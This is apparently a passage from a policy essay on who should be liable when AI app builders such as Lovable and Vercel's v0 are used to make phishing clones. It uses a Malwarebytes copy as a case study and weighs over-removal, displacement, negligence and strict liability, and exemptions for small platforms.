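The model provider can act earliest, and one change to its model can protect the customers of many builders. However, it has to judge a request without knowing whether the user owns the brand involved. A builder such as Lovable can ask the user for proof of ownership.

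*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that a model developer's liability should shrink when another company strips out the model's safeguards, while that company's liability should grow. Lovable chooses which model handles each request. If it picked a model with weak safeguards, or weakened a model's safeguards with its own instructions, it would be unfair to put most of the blame for a fake UPS page on the model provider.

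Under Lovable's terms, customers own what the AI produces, but this is a poor reason to make them responsible for everything, because they don't control Lovable's scanner or its abuse inbox. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that liability for each part of an AI system should fall on whoever controls that part, even if someone else is recorded as the owner.

A bank can recognise a fake copy of its own login page more easily than anyone else, but it can't take the page down. Lichtman and Posner compare self-protection online to crossing the road, where pedestrians should be careful but drivers must be too. Banks should look for fakes, but Lovable couldn't ignore a victim's report just because the bank had missed one.

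### The Malwarebytes clone

The fake Malwarebytes site mentioned earlier shows how a single scam can use several companies' services. The criminals used Vercel's v0 to copy the real site, then published the copy on their own .org domain, at a hosting address that appears to be unrelated to v0. They took payments through PayPal and advertised the site through comment spam and links they inserted into other people's websites.

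Vercel had the first chance to stop the cloned page. Its tool v0 lets a user paste in the address of an existing site and get a close copy, so Vercel could have asked for proof of control over the original domain before copying a well-known company's site. This would have been a minor nuisance for a freelance designer with permission to copy the site. Once the code was on another server, Vercel could still close the user's account and look for other clones, but it couldn't remove the page.

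The host could remove the page without knowing which AI had written it. The registrar could suspend the domain, which is usually a drastic step, but this one had "installmalwarebytes" in its name and no known honest users. PayPal could freeze the seller's account, even though the payment screen hid the seller's name from buyers. Malwarebytes blocked the domain in its own software and requested takedowns.

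A duty on Vercel alone would leave the existing site online. If only the host had a duty, the criminals could make another clone with v0 and publish it elsewhere. Each company therefore needs a duty for the part it controls. The duties also have to be independent, or the host and the registrar might each wait for the other to act.

Dividing the compensation is harder. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from American law on toxic waste cleanup, under which each contributor pays its share of the cost and must prove any claim that it owes less. Vercel could point out that the domain's owner had been impersonating Malwarebytes for years without v0. The buyers could answer that v0 made the site much more convincing. There is no obvious formula for calculating Vercel's share from these arguments.

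Giving every supplier a duty also has dangers. EFF's *Upstream Providers* warns that people who want to censor a site can approach its suppliers one after another until one gives in. The itch.io shutdown described earlier is an example. It would be safer to start with the company that can remove only the disputed page, and to involve the registrar only if that company fails to act or doesn't exist.

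### Removing too much

Many free-speech lawyers worry that platforms will remove lawful pages to protect themselves. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin (2018) calls this "collateral censorship", in which a government controls one person's speech by threatening somebody else. He expects internet companies to block too much because they have little reason to defend a stranger's page, whereas a newspaper has a reason to defend its reporters' work. An app-building platform's AI writes the page, a little like a newspaper's staff, but the platform has no more reason than an ordinary host to defend it.

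*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) argues that one more customer brings in so little money that dropping a risky website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. A customer on a free plan may bring in nothing.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a page has probability q of being phishing. Leaving a phishing page up costs the platform H in liability, and removing an honest page costs it v in lost business. A platform that cares only about money removes the page when:

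q × H > (1 − q) × v, or q > v / (H + v)

Suppose H is $10,000, roughly what Moore and Clayton's estimates imply for a phishing page's first day, and an honest free project is worth $5 to the platform but $500 in total to everyone, including its owner and visitors. If the platform were liable for H, it would remove any page with more than a 0.05% chance of being phishing, or about 1 in 2,000. If it also took the full $500 into account, it would remove only pages with more than a 4.8% chance, or about 1 in 21. With no liability, its only financial reason to remove pages would be its reputation.

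There is some evidence that platforms overreact. In 2018 Congress removed part of Section 230's protection for content related to prostitution and sex trafficking. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that platforms then took down lawful material too, including sex education and sex workers' warnings about dangerous clients. Phishing is easier to recognise than most speech about sex, so a phishing law might do less damage.

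Lichtman and Posner don't think the danger of overreaction justifies immunity. They point out that restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops, but nobody suggests that cities should stop enforcing the health code to keep restaurants open. They would use a tax break or another subsidy to keep useful customers online. Such subsidies would be hard to target at free apps, because a government would struggle to tell a valuable hobby project from an abandoned test.

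Another option is to make platforms pay for wrongful removals too. In the example, a platform that owed $495 for each one would use the 4.8% threshold. But few people would sue over a free project, so a quick appeal and a fine for ignoring appeals would probably work better.

### What if the phishers go elsewhere?

A strict rule for commercial builders could push criminals towards the free copies of v0 mentioned earlier, which may have no moderation. Zittrain predicted a similar shift in 2006, when he wrote that if networks no longer had a central company to regulate, people harmed by abuse would demand controls on the software's authors instead. For AI builders, such controls would mostly burden volunteers who share their code, since criminals can keep using old copies.

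However, a criminal who runs a copy of v0 on their own computer still needs a host and usually a domain, so duties on the companies that provide them would still apply. A page on the criminal's own domain would also lack the trusted web address that Strutt and Piscitello describe.

Displacement could therefore reduce harm even if nobody gave up phishing. In the FreePhish study, Google Safe Browsing missed roughly 55% of phishing pages on free builders, on the more cautious reading of the figures, but only about 26% of those on their own domains. If all the phishers on free builders moved to their own domains, and Google caught their pages at the same rate as other phishing pages there, it would miss about half as many of their pages. The gain would disappear if they moved from Lovable to another trusted free host. This is a good reason to apply a duty to all such hosts, not just those that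 use AI.

### How to write the duty

Under strict liability, a platform pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts don't have to decide what the platform should have done, and the platform has a reason to consider how much free hosting to offer. But Lovable would have to pay even for harm caused by an arithmetic-puzzle page that no reasonable scanner would have caught. It might then end its free plan, as Heroku did.

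Negligence requires only reasonable care. To use invented figures, if scanning for brand names cost a builder $50,000 a year and prevented $1 million in thefts, skipping it would be careless. The builder would not have to spend $5 million on human reviewers to prevent the same thefts. ICLE's *A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform* (2021) favours this approach because courts and regulators could adjust the standard as technology changes. But a small builder might not know what the standard was until somebody sued. The victim would also have to prove what the builder should have done differently, even though the builder has most of the records.

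A conditional exemption from liability gives platforms more certainty by protecting those that follow approved practices. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes something similar for advanced AI developers. Those that joined a private oversight scheme would be exempt from injury and negligence claims over users' misuse, but would still have to meet duties set by legislation. A weaker version would presume that the company wasn't liable and let the victim try to prove otherwise. If the full exemption covered the model provider but not the app builder that uses the model, a phishing victim could sue only the app builder, even if the model provider could have prevented the theft more cheaply.

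Fixed procedures, such as providing a working report form and giving a reason for every removal, are the easiest to check, but a platform can follow them all and still host a lot of phishing. Targets measure results, but platforms can manipulate an abuse rate, and a one-hour removal deadline encourages staff to delete pages without looking at them.

Interisle mostly proposes procedures. It wants domain sellers and hosts to check customers' details at sign-up, vet customers who need to open accounts in bulk, and limit how quickly those customers can open them. It also wants sellers and hosts to look for suspicious activity before activating a service, and to suspend all the accounts of any phisher they find. Its call for industry policies that measurably reduce abuse is closer to a target. The registrars' contract with ICANN shows that an industry can negotiate a binding rule, but also that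 it may choose vague words like "promptly".

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2012), a civil-liberties group, takes nearly the opposite view. It warns that liability and monitoring costs discourage companies from letting people post at all, and it prefers measures that don't burden intermediaries. This objection applies most strongly to Interisle's checks on everyone who signs up. Suspending a known phisher's other accounts affects far fewer honest people, provided the platform doesn't mistake a web agency's client accounts for one criminal's aliases.

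### Small platforms

Large companies can more easily afford legal duties. The Cato Institute puts the cost of getting a lawsuit dismissed early at about $15,000 to $40,000, and sometimes up to $80,000. A full case can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The institute also cites a study in which 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8% of digital music start-ups, which have less legal protection. But music start-ups usually also need licences from record companies, so liability may explain only part of the difference.

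Exempting small platforms would leave some phishing uncovered. In 2023, eight companies hosted 80% of the phishing attacks that Interisle counted on subdomain providers. A rule covering only those eight would have missed about 60,000 attacks. The companies that host the most phishing also change quickly, as GitBook's rise showed, so a law that named companies or relied on last year's figures would often be out of date.

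The threshold could depend on staff, revenue or the number of free pages a company hosts. Staff numbers are a poor measure for AI builders, because a handful of people can run a service with hundreds of thousands of pages. A revenue threshold would exempt a start-up that gives everything away. A page count tracks the risk better, but phishers may choose builders just below the limit. A grace period for new companies would exempt them when they have the least experience with abuse.

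The threshold can differ from duty to duty. A two-person builder may be unable to afford round-the-clock reviewers or an outside audit, but it can still read its abuse reports. If it can't keep up with them, it could limit free publishing until it can.
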